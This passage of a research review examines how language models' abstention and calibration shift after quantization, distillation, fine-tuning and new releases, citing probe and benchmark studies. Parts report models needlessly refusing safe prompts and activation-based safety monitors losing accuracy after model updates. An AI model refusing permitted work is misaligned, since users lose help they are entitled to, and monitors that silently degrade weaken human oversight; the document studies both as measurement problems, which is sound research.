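The consequences could be more serious for agents, which work over many steps and may take irreversible actions. An agent can abstain by stopping or asking for help partway through a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "calibration-transfer gap", the error that appears when a confidence estimate fitted to a teacher agent is used on a student.

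Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the teacher has a 98% chance of getting each one right while the student has a 93% chance. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the teacher completes 67% of its tasks and the student completes 23%. A monitor that stops a task when the chance of success drops below 50% would let the student start most tasks if it still relied on the teacher's success rate. (In practice, errors at different steps are often related, so the exact figures would differ.)

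The student's mistakes also lead it into situations that the teacher rarely encountered, where nobody has checked the monitor's estimates. On-policy distillation might help, because the student trains on situations it gets into itself. But Lin and colleagues found no test of whether it narrows the gap.

None of the 120 core papers in their review measures whether confidence in completing a whole task is calibrated on the student's own attempts. The closest work they found distills calibrated estimates for single turns. A developer who replaces an agent with a distilled copy would therefore need to measure how often the copy succeeds before reusing the teacher's rule for when to stop.

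## Experiments on quantization

Quantization only rounds the weights of an existing model, whereas distillation produces a new one. Developers usually accept a quantized copy if its accuracy stays about the same, even though many individual answers can change.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that quantization changes about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A model usually has more right answers than wrong ones, but the right answers tend to win by a larger margin, so a smaller share of them change. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and quantization changes 2% of the right answers (14) and 14% of the wrong ones (42). If a third of those 42 become right, the model gains 14 right answers and loses 14. Its accuracy is still 70%, although 56 answers have changed.

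*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats rounding as noise added to the margin between two options. If the margin is z times the typical size of the noise, the chance that rounding flips the choice is Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is 31% at z = 0.5, 16% at z = 1 and 2% at z = 2. The paper tested the formula on reward models, which score other models' replies. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89 to 100% of the flips had z below 2.

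The choice between answering and abstaining has a margin too, so rounding should mostly affect questions near the boundary. Whether the model then abstains more or less often depends on where the questions lie as well as on the noise. If 300 questions are just on the abstaining side and 100 just on the answering side, and a tenth of each group flips, the model gives 30 new answers and 10 new abstentions. A test that scores only forced answers would miss these changes.

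### Confidence after rounding

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results on confidence. It tested several older models stored at 4 bits using GPTQ, which rounds weights layer by layer and uses sample text to limit the error. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the average probability for the right option fell from 56.8% to 53.7% for LLaMA 7B and from 61.1% to 59.7% for Mistral 7B. Calibration error generally rose, though not for every model and task. Confidence shifted most on questions where the original model was least sure.

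However, these models were already badly overconfident before quantization. On HellaSwag, LLaMA 7B's average confidence in its chosen answers was 97%, but its accuracy was 57%. Quantization added only about 4 points to a calibration error of 38 points.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found mostly small shifts in calibration at 8 and 4 bits, which varied by model and task. Calibration tended to improve in Mistral 7B and to stay the same or get worse in two Qwen2.5 models. The largest drop in confidence, 13% for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B on detecting toxic comments, came with a 14% drop in accuracy. A drop in confidence can be appropriate, since a less accurate model should abstain more.

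In *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a more consistent loss. They compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies on science and commonsense questions. They measured confidence either as the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was right, or as the confidence the model stated. The quantized copies did worse in 41 of 48 measurements. Llama 3.1 8B's error rose by as much as 48%, while all of Mistral's changes were under 3%.

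Half of those measurements use the paper's own error measure, which rewards overconfidence. For a question the model has a 60% chance of getting right, a confidence of c gives an expected error of 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c = 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at 100% confidence. The other half use the Brier score, which doesn't have this flaw. It is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score rose in 21 of 24 comparisons, though lower accuracy or worse discrimination could also raise it.

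*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that quantization did not consistently improve or worsen calibration in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Of 80 changes in expected calibration error, 11 were statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Six of the 11 were improvements.

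The largest increase in calibration error, 0.154, was in a tiny model that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on yes-or-no questions. Quantizing it to 4 bits reduced its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%. After Abbas and colleagues corrected for this shift towards "no", calibration error was slightly lower than before quantization. A change in calibration error can therefore reflect a shift towards one answer rather than a change in how well the model's confidence predicts whether it is right.

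### Repairing confidence with a learned prompt

Zhong and colleagues also tried to improve calibration without changing the quantized weights. They placed 256 vectors, called a soft prompt, before the word embeddings of each question and trained these vectors on up to 4,000 examples from each of the two datasets. Each example included the question, the right answer, the model's answer and whether the model's answer was correct.

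Calibration error fell in 38 of 48 cases. For Mistral, the Brier score fell by 26 to 44%. For Qwen2.5 7B, stated confidence improved greatly, but the paper's own error measure for yes-or-no confidence rose by 40 to 53%.

The gains for Mistral are much larger than the damage from quantization, which had changed the model's Brier score by less than 3%. Most of the error that the soft prompt removed must therefore have existed before quantization. The method looks more like a general way to improve calibration than a fix specific to quantization error.

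Zhong and colleagues report that their method beat temperature scaling and isotonic regression, a more flexible order-preserving rescaling, on every measure, but their figures show one exception. The two competing methods also did suspiciously badly. On science questions that Mistral answered with about 65% accuracy, both had Brier scores of about 0.25 or worse, whereas stating 65% confidence every time would have scored about 0.23.

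The soft prompt also changed the models' answers. Mistral's accuracy rose by an average of 7 percentage points on the two datasets used for training, while Llama's accuracy on a broader exam fell by less than 2 points. Adding such a prompt therefore changes again which questions a model can answer correctly, so a developer would need to check any abstention threshold against the new answers.

### Self-knowledge by subject

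Quantization might change how well a model judges its own answers in particular subjects, even if its average calibration hardly changes. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits. It used two measures of how well the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers. AUROC measures this separation directly, while the M-ratio compares it with the separation expected given the model's performance.

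| Subject | M-ratio, 16 bits / about 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits / about 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 1.54 / 0.61 | 0.680 / 0.710 |
| History | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.672 / 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.80 / 1.21 | 0.668 / 0.629 |
| Science | 1.44 / 1.35 | 0.643 / 0.619 |

When subjects were ranked by M-ratio, arts fell from first at 16 bits to last after quantization. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two precisions, but the correlation calculated from the figures in the table is −0.2. The ranking by AUROC didn't change.

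The M-ratio result is probably weak evidence about the effects of quantization. Science has the highest M-ratio of the four subjects here, but it had the lowest on a different set of trivia questions at the same 5-bit precision. Cacioli acknowledges that the measure is unstable when performance is low. The AUROC result is more reassuring, but it covers only one model and four subjects, and three of the 16-bit scores are almost tied. Although the order of the subjects didn't change, the score for geography fell by 0.039, which a developer using confidence to decide when to abstain might notice.

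### Quantization compared with pruning and distillation

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared quantization with distillation and pruning, which removes weights. The table shows each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original model's score.

| Llama 3.1 8B / Qwen2.5 7B | Knowledge | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 100 / 99 | 91 / 93 | 98 / 93 |
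| GPTQ, 4 bits | 100 / 99 | 93 / 94 | 84 / 87 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97 / 100 | 91 / 95 | 102 / 96 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 84 / 90 | 89 / 94 | 101 / 77 |
| Distillation (Minitron-Width / Low-Rank Clone) | 95 / 92 | 54 / 96 | 84 / 72 |

The quantized copies kept nearly all their knowledge but lost 5 to 9% of their truthfulness score, which covers misinformation, hallucination and sycophancy. Distillation was less predictable. One student model lost almost half of its truthfulness score, while another lost only 4%.

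Across 17 compressed models, truthfulness tended to be higher in models that kept more of their general performance (rank correlation 0.73), but safety was almost uncorrelated with general performance (−0.04). Neither score measures abstention separately. The safety score combines refusing harmful requests with not refusing safe ones, so a model that refused more often could gain on one part and lose on the other.

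### Indirect evidence from safety refusals

Two studies from November 2026 separate those two errors. They are only indirect evidence on abstention, because they measure safety refusals.

Abbas and colleagues gave their eight small models 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of needless safety refusals. At 4 bits, needless refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 points in Llama 3.2 1B, but fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 points in SmolLM2 360M. Increases and decreases largely cancelled out in the average refusal rate across all eight models, which was 18.6% at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits.

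The pooled change is only 0.5 points because increases in some models cancel decreases in others. The average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is more than 6 points across the eight models, even if we count only these four changes and treat the other four models as unchanged. A developer who deploys Qwen2.5-0.5B gets that model's 22-point increase rather than the pooled change.

Changes can also cancel out within one model, as they did in Gemma after distillation. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found similar cancellation in three chat models. In one test, 8-bit rounding changed the judged outcome for 3 to 10% of harmful requests but moved the overall rate of harmful replies by at most 1.2 percentage points. Kaya treats these changes as a baseline, since small disturbances with no overall effect can still change the outcomes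 of many individual requests.

In Kaya's 4-bit copies, the change in refusal rate also depended on the type of prompt. Llama 3.2 3B refused about as many ordinary safe prompts as before quantization, but its refusal rate on benign requests written in the style of an attack rose by 5.7 percentage points. Qwen3 4B's refusal rate on those requests fell by 8.6 points.

Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of equal size to test whether any errors of that size would have the same effect. The random errors sometimes increased and sometimes decreased refusals of harmful requests, with an average change close to zero, while the real errors produced clear shifts in two models. Different 4-bit methods also gave different results on the same model, so testing one 4-bit copy doesn't show how a copy made with another method will behave.

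### Choosing "unknown" at lower precision

The experiments that come closest to testing "I don't know" answers use BBQ, the social bias benchmark from the distillation experiments. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models at five precisions on the 12,148 questions for which "unknown" is the correct answer. The models chose it 76.4% of the time at 16 bits and 63.1% at 3 bits, and the rate fell with each reduction in precision.

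The next table shows how many questions got no stereotyped answers at 16 bits but got at least one in five attempts after quantization. It also shows the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| New stereotyped answers / rise in perplexity | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% / −0.2% | 1.3% / 1.5% | 3.4% / 10.5% | 21.1% / 83.3% |
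| Mistral 7B | 0.9% / 0.05% | 0.9% / 0.4% | 5.6% / 2.8% | 17.7% / 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% / 0.05% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 2.2% / 4.0% | 6.0% / 27.5% |

The damage at 3 bits is far too large to be resampling noise, but the 8-bit figures may be nothing more. Rath and Maliakkal argue that standard quality measures miss these changes. That is plausible for Mistral at 4 bits, but at 3 bits perplexity rose by at least 10% in every model, which should alert a developer. (Their summary puts the rise at 4 bits at under 3% for all three models, but their own table shows larger rises for two of them.)

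That test could detect only under-refusal. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) also included BBQ questions with enough context to answer. It tested ten models, each with five kinds of quantization, and found drift toward both under-refusal and over-refusal.

SmolLM2 1.7B changed the most under a form of 8-bit quantization that also rounds activations. Its needless choices of "unknown" rose by 16 percentage points and its correct choices of "unknown" by 11, while accuracy fell only from 43.3% to 42.9%. Qwen3 1.7B changed in the opposite direction at 4 bits, abstaining needlessly less often and giving more biased answers.

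Prompt wording also mattered. For SmolLM2, the increase in needless abstention ranged from 4 to 32 points across five prompts. Only 13 of the 50 model-quantization combinations moved in the same direction under all five prompts. If each direction were a coin toss, we would expect about 3, so some of the drift is probably real. But one prompt isn't enough to establish its direction.

Rounding activations creates another measurement problem. Abbas and colleagues found that with one common 8-bit method, regrouping the questions a model processed together changed 0.8 to 6.4% of its answers. In two of six models, regrouping changed more answers than quantization did.

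### Could rounding erase abstention training?

Training a model to abstain may change each weight only slightly, and rounding could undo such small changes. If the rounding step is 0.1 and training moves a weight from 0.51 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses this mechanism to explain why models trained to forget certain information often recover it when quantized to 4 bits.

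*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), however, studied a preference that models had learned during fine-tuning and found that over 99% of the fine-tuning change survived two kinds of 4-bit rounding. Rounding may erase the change in some weights but enlarge it in others, so the overall change can remain. Even so, the two methods shifted the learned preference in opposite directions. Quantization may therefore alter an abstention policy even if it preserves the weight changes from abstention training.

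### The missing experiment

No study appears to have directly tested whether a model's "I don't know" still matches its knowledge after quantization to 8 or fewer bits. The BBQ studies instead test whether a model recognizes that a question lacks the context needed to answer it, and they offer "unknown" as an answer choice.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a confidence cut-off at 16, 8 and 4 bits, refitting it at each precision. The measured risk stayed below the 10% limit at all three, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps the 16-bit cut-off after quantizing the model.

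A direct test would start with several models trained to abstain on factual questions they get wrong. Researchers would make 8-, 4- and 3-bit copies of each model with more than one quantization method, then ask every copy the same questions with known answers. They would then go over the declined questions a second time, as Pan and colleagues did, to measure over-refusal and under-refusal relative to what each copy can answer correctly.

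Repeated runs of the original model would show how much abstention varies without quantization, and testing several prompts would show whether any drift is consistently in the same direction. Applying the original confidence cut-off to the quantized copies would show whether a policy outside the model holds up better under quantization than one learned in its weights.

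## Measurements inside the model: is the uncertainty signal lost or only unexpressed?

A model that stops saying "I don't know" after further training may have lost the information about which questions it can't answer, or it may still have that information but not use it. If the information survives, a small repair might restore abstention, or a developer could read the information from the activations and withhold doubtful answers. Otherwise, the model has to learn again which questions it can't answer.

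The model's replies look the same whether the uncertainty signal is lost or only unexpressed, so researchers use probes. They train a probe on the original model to separate, for example, answerable from unanswerable questions, then apply it unchanged to a later version. They can also train a new probe on the later version.

| Old probe on the later version | Fresh probe on the later version | Likely explanation | Possible repair |
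|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal is where it was | Reconnect it to the model's replies, or use the probe |
| Fails | Works | The signal has moved | Realign or retrain the probe |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is gone | Train the model again |

A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. If a linear probe fails, a more complex one might still succeed.

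### Abstention lost and quickly regained

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct became much worse at declining unanswerable questions after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Ordinary abstention training then restored much of the lost abstention after only 60 gradient updates.

Shi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a test of false premises. These probes still had a high AUROC on the fine-tuned model, and new probes trained on the fine-tuned model worked at every layer. The results were similar after LoRA and full fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's awareness of its limits intact and damages only its ability to express that awareness.

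The quick recovery is weak evidence for this, because a model can easily learn to say "I don't know" more often. The probes are better evidence, but they show only that the fine-tuned model still recognized faulty questions, not that it could predict which valid questions it would get wrong.

### Restoring selected neurons

If the signal survives, retraining the whole model may be unnecessary. The proposed repair, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), instead returns some of the weights to their values before fine-tuning:

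1. Measure how much each neuron (here, a row of a weight matrix) matters for 128 examples of honest behaviour and for 128 examples of the new task. The measure is the average squared gradient of the loss.
2. In each layer, select the half of the neurons with the highest value of h × log(h/k), where h is a neuron's importance for honesty and k its importance for the task.
3. Keep this selection only in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most, relative to their original size. This leaves 20% of the weights.
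4. Return those neurons to their original values.
5. Adjust them so that each layer's outputs on the honesty examples stay close to the original model's, since the neighbouring neurons still have their fine-tuned values. The adjustment uses second derivatives and needs no training run.

The next table compares HCNR with other ways of repairing the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, averaged over five tests.

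| Repair | Extra examples | Weights changed | Time | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 31.1 | 30.65% |
| Ordinary abstention training | 5,000 | 100% | 8.8 min | 33.4 | 27.05% |
| DPO | 5,000 | 100% | 42.8 min | 37.4 | 29.00% |
| ORPO (a related preference method) | 9,000 | 100% | 31.0 min | 39.9 | 29.60% |
| HCNR | 256 | 20% | 3.9 min | 42.6 | 30.30% |

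HCNR needed the fewest resources of the repairs and gave the largest gap. The final adjustment mattered a great deal. Without it, the gap was 33.1 points, hardly more than with no repair. Choosing neurons at random but keeping the adjustment gave 36.3 points. Choosing the right neurons helped more after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, where the gap rose from 34.6 to 41.8 points without the adjustment and to 46.2 with it.

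According to the paper's summary, HCNR recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty. This looks like a relative rise in F1, which was 40% after HotpotQA and 28% after the medical questions, rather than the share of lost honesty that the method restored. F1 is also a poor measure here, because a model that declines every question scores 67% if half of them are unanswerable. One competing method scored almost exactly 67% on three tests, with a refusal gap of only 1 to 7 points.

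F1 and the refusal gap together reveal how often a model declined each kind of question, assuming that the tests are evenly split, which fits the published scores:

| Test (share of unanswerable / answerable questions declined) | Fine-tuned model | After HCNR |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | 50% / 26% | 89% / 71% |
| NEC (nonexistent concepts) | 24% / 10% | 82% / 46% |
| RefuNQ (altered real questions) | 20% / 3% | 79% / 41% |
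| KUQ (known and unknown questions) | 54% / 4% | 92% / 30% |

HCNR therefore made the model decline many more answerable questions too. Some of these refusals may have been right, since the model might not have known the answers, but we can't tell how many from the scores. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, but this isn't much reassurance because it covers only the task the model had just trained on.

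Like SEAT, HCNR aims for the original model's policy, so it could also make a model decline questions it has since learned to answer.

### Why another study saw the distinction disappear

Shen and colleagues found the opposite. In their plots of activations, questions about fictitious authors mixed with questions about well-known facts after fine-tuning. Both groups used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and tried both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the model and the training method probably don't explain the conflict.

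The measures might detect a separation that the plots don't show. The plots show the directions along which activations vary most, while a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates two labelled groups. Suppose the groups are 1 unit apart along a direction in which each group varies by 0.2, but all the activations vary by 10 units along the plotted directions. The plot would show a single cloud, even though a probe could separate the groups almost perfectly.

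The questions also differed in how a model could recognize them as unanswerable. A false premise is visible in the question itself, but a fictitious author's name can look like any other, so the model has to recognize that it has no information about the person. Shen and colleagues found that the competing methods preserved abstention less well on questions of this second kind than on those with explicit clues such as "imaginary".

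The training may also have weakened the distinction. Their model had memorized facts about fictitious companies, so it had learned that questions about some unfamiliar names do have answers, whereas HotpotQA asks about real people and things. One could test this directly by training a probe on the original model to separate fictitious authors from real ones and applying it to the models in the plots, but neither group did this.

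Both studies covered many layers, but their main plots show the final layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Other experiments suggest that further training changes this position more than most others.

### Where the answer forms

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions on two judgments unrelated to abstention: whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and whether a statement is true. It measures discrimination with d′, which is 0 for guessing, about 1 for an AUROC of 0.76 and about 2 for an AUROC of 0.92.

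In the authorship tests, probes trained on one version of a model and applied to the other lost at most 0.15 in d′, averaged across models, when they used activations from the text itself. Many of these probes scored near the maximum, which could hide damage, but the loss was also small for short chat messages, where scores were not near the maximum. When the probes used activations from the last position of the prompt, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. New probes trained there still worked, though after post-training they worked less well on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families.

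The models used this information poorly in their answers. Probes and simple word counts separated human from AI texts well, but many answers were near chance or ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average.

To find where the change came from, Laubrock copied activations between the base and SFT versions of two models. From layer 14 of 32 onwards, copying activations from the text had no effect on judgments of textbook summaries, but copying activations from the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred much or all of the difference between the versions. In one model, Apertus, the text activations also mattered in the lower layers.

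Swapping layers between the two versions showed that the weight changes that lowered d′ could be well before the final layers. On the summaries, d′ was 0.43 for the base version of Apertus and −0.04 for the SFT version. Replacing the SFT version's first 8 layers with the base version's raised d′ to 0.59, and the reverse swap lowered it to −0.50. A repair limited to the last few layers might therefore have missed the cause.

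Post-training could also improve how models used information they already encoded. Several base models gave poor answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", even though probes could separate the true ones from the false ones. Post-training mostly fixed these answers.

A separate experiment tested whether a few examples could change how a model uses the information it represents. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on chats. The features that indicated AI authorship in news indicated the opposite in chats. Abstention training could have a similar problem if, for example, an obscure name suggests that the model doesn't know the answer to a trivia question, but not to a question in a subject it was trained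 on.

### Probes that go out of date

A probe fitted before further training can fail afterward even when the model still encodes the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this in small transformers trained on template stories, using probes that recovered details such as names and places. After 1,500 more training steps, the original probes performed near chance.

The repair needed about 7,000 pairs of activations, but no labels. Each pair comes from running the same text through the two versions of the model, and the pairs are used to fit an affine map:

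old activation ≈ A × new activation + b

Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restored its performance in all nine cases tested, including six that matched separately trained models. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or mixed some directions.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found similar drift in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Its probes detected safety-related properties, such as harmful requests and private information, so this is indirect evidence about abstention.

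| Change to the model | Old probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantization alone | 1.9% |
| LoRA | 43.3% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | 53.8% |

Small average losses can matter at strict cut-offs. Across all the changes, the harmfulness probes' AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

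Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. An alignment map fitted without labels also repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a case as repaired if the map recovered half the loss or brought AUROC above 0.70, but recovery was usually much better than that. The privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, returned to about their original level.

If the later model has learned many new answers, a map that fits its activations to the old model's could partly reproduce the old model's uncertainty. For abstention, it would be safer to fit the map on pairs from subjects in which the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

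Further training can also erase information rather than move it. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, another small model, to keep certain words from the text easy for a probe to read, then continued ordinary training without that objective. After 250 steps, even newly trained probes identified the right word among 64 candidates only 32% of the time, down from 99%. After 2,000 steps, their accuracy was 17%. Applying the objective at every tenth step kept it at 89%.

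An uncertainty signal that exists only because of abstention training might fade in the same way, while one that is also needed to predict text might survive. This is a guess, because neither study tested an uncertainty signal.

### Predicting what a later version will get right

Predicting from the current model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly is harder than detecting a false premise in the question. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's success on general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding questions before it wrote an answer. Linear probes reached an average AUROC of only 0.58. A small transformer that used the activations from every layer reached 0.79 on the same checkpoint.

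The transformer probe also worked on checkpoints later than the one it was trained on. A probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining had an AUROC of 0.76 at that step and 0.75 at the last checkpoint. For a probe trained at step 400,000 of Apertus 8B, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.74 by step 2,627,000, while a new probe trained at that later step reached 0.79. Another design, which adapted the model's own weights with LoRA, had a larger drop in AUROC, from 0.67 to 0.57 over the OLMo run.

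Liu and colleagues infer that the relation between activations and success is "an invariant property of the model architecture". But a probe would also transfer well if it had mainly learned which questions are generally hard, since those questions tend to stay hard.

Their test on damaged models fits this simpler explanation. They added random noise to the weights of one OLMo checkpoint and compared its actual success rate with the rate the probe predicted:

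| Noise level | Actual success | Predicted success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 51.6% | 0.789 |
| 0.1 | 45.9% | 50.4% | 0.776 |
| 0.2 | 29.2% | 45.6% | 0.760 |

The probe still ranked the questions almost as well, but at the higher noise level it overestimated success by 16 points, so a fixed cut-off would let through too many wrong answers. Lowering the predictions could correct the average. A better test of self-knowledge would use only questions on which the model's success had changed between checkpoints, because a general sense of difficulty wouldn't help much there.

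### How confidence leads to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether models act on their confidence. It asked them 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with four answers each, first without the option to abstain and then with it. Every question had a correct answer.

GPT-4o, since superseded, got 63.7% of questions right in a first round where it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its first-round confidence predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easy it was to find relevant information. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, but the change was gradual, so it sometimes answered below that level and abstained above it.

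GPT-4o's confidence signal influenced when it abstained, but the model used the signal inefficiently. It was right on 69% of the questions it answered, and would have got about 60% of the others right if its choices among the four options had stayed the same. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.90 on separate questions, so if it had answered only the 43% of questions it was most confident about, about 90% of its answers should have been correct.

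When the prompt stated a threshold, GPT-4o abstained too often. With a threshold of 46%, it still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. The models also rated their confidence in words. These ratings were less accurate than the confidence scores, but they helped predict abstention even after accounting for those scores. A probe that matches only one kind of confidence may therefore miss part of what drives the decision to abstain.

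The researchers tested causation in Gemma 3 27B by changing its activations. They averaged the activations separately for 25 correctly answered questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention rose to 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

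They attribute 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model converts confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it seems, because they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. The direction they added may therefore partly represent abstention itself. Their measure of changed confidence also includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the outcome the measure is meant to explain.

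The experiment shows that researchers can greatly change how often a model abstains without retraining it, but not that this helps the model choose which questions to answer. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Linear probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the model may have had little information to help it choose better.

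The threshold account also offers a way to interpret the HCNR results. This interpretation assumes that a model gives each question a doubt score, that the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model declines above a threshold. The refusal rates before and after the repair then imply that the separation between the two curves (d′) went from 0.62 to 0.66 on FalseQA, from 1.07 to 1.03 on RefuNQ and from 1.83 to 1.93 on KUQ. It improved much only on nonexistent concepts, from 0.57 to 1.01. On the other three tests, HCNR seems mainly to have lowered the threshold.

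## Observations of released models from one version to the next

The experiments so far tried to change one thing about a model at a time. When a company releases a new version of a model, it usually changes the training data and the rewards together, and perhaps the model's size, and publishes little about any of them. Comparing the two versions shows how the behavior users see has changed, but rarely what caused the change.

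The comparison also can't show what happens to an abstention policy that nobody maintains. A developer may retrain abstention before every release, in which case users see only the combined effect of the drift and the retraining.

### What the hallucination rate counts

Most of the public figures come from a test of factual recall that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, runs new models on it as they come out. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the average is multiplied by 100. The penalty of 1 for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

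The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions, so a rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the answers are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model gave 10 wrong answers and abstained 45 times, so its hallucination rate was 10/55, or 18%. Its under-refusal rate was 10/40, or 25%, because that rate excludes the 15 questions it declined but could have answered. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

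The rate can also change without any change in abstention. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets half of them right. Its rate is 67%, because 40 of the 60 questions it didn't get right were wrong answers rather than abstentions. If training then corrects 20 of the wrong answers, the rate falls to 20/40, or 50%, although the model still declines the same 20 questions. It is therefore safer to convert the rate into the shares of all questions answered wrongly and declined before comparing versions.

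Scores from before and after October 2026 are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. The scores below come from the original version unless marked otherwise.

### More abstention at about the same accuracy

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the benchmark when it came out in November 2025, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) put its hallucination rate at 88%. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) put the newer model's accuracy at 53% and described it as comparable to the older model's.

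If both models got 53% of the questions right, that leaves 47% for each. Gemini 3 Pro answered 88% of those wrongly, or 41% of all questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered half of them wrongly, or about 24% of all questions. The implied scores are 12 and 30, a difference of 18 points, which is close to the 17 that Artificial Analysis reported.

The next table shows the same calculation for a pair of Claude models and adds a pair of OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a different set of short factual questions. "Neither" means an abstention or, on AA-Omniscience, a partial answer.

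| Older → newer model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% → 53% | 41% → 24% | 6% → 24% | 88% → 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% → 67% | 22% → 24% | 13% → 9% | 64% → 73% |
| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA) | 24% → 22% | 75% → 26% | 1% → 52% | 99% → 33% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

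Accuracy here counts only the correct answers a model gave, so the Gemini figures don't establish how much knowledge changed between versions. The simplest reading is that abstention changed a great deal while knowledge hardly changed. But Gemini 3.1 Pro might have been able to answer more questions than its predecessor and abstained on some of them, leaving accuracy level. A second pass like Pan and colleagues' would settle this.

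The cause is unknown. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Google did not disclose the model's size or describe its training methods in any detail, but said it used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and theorem proving. So a model whose training includes reasoning can still abstain much more than its predecessor. Google may well have trained abstention separately.

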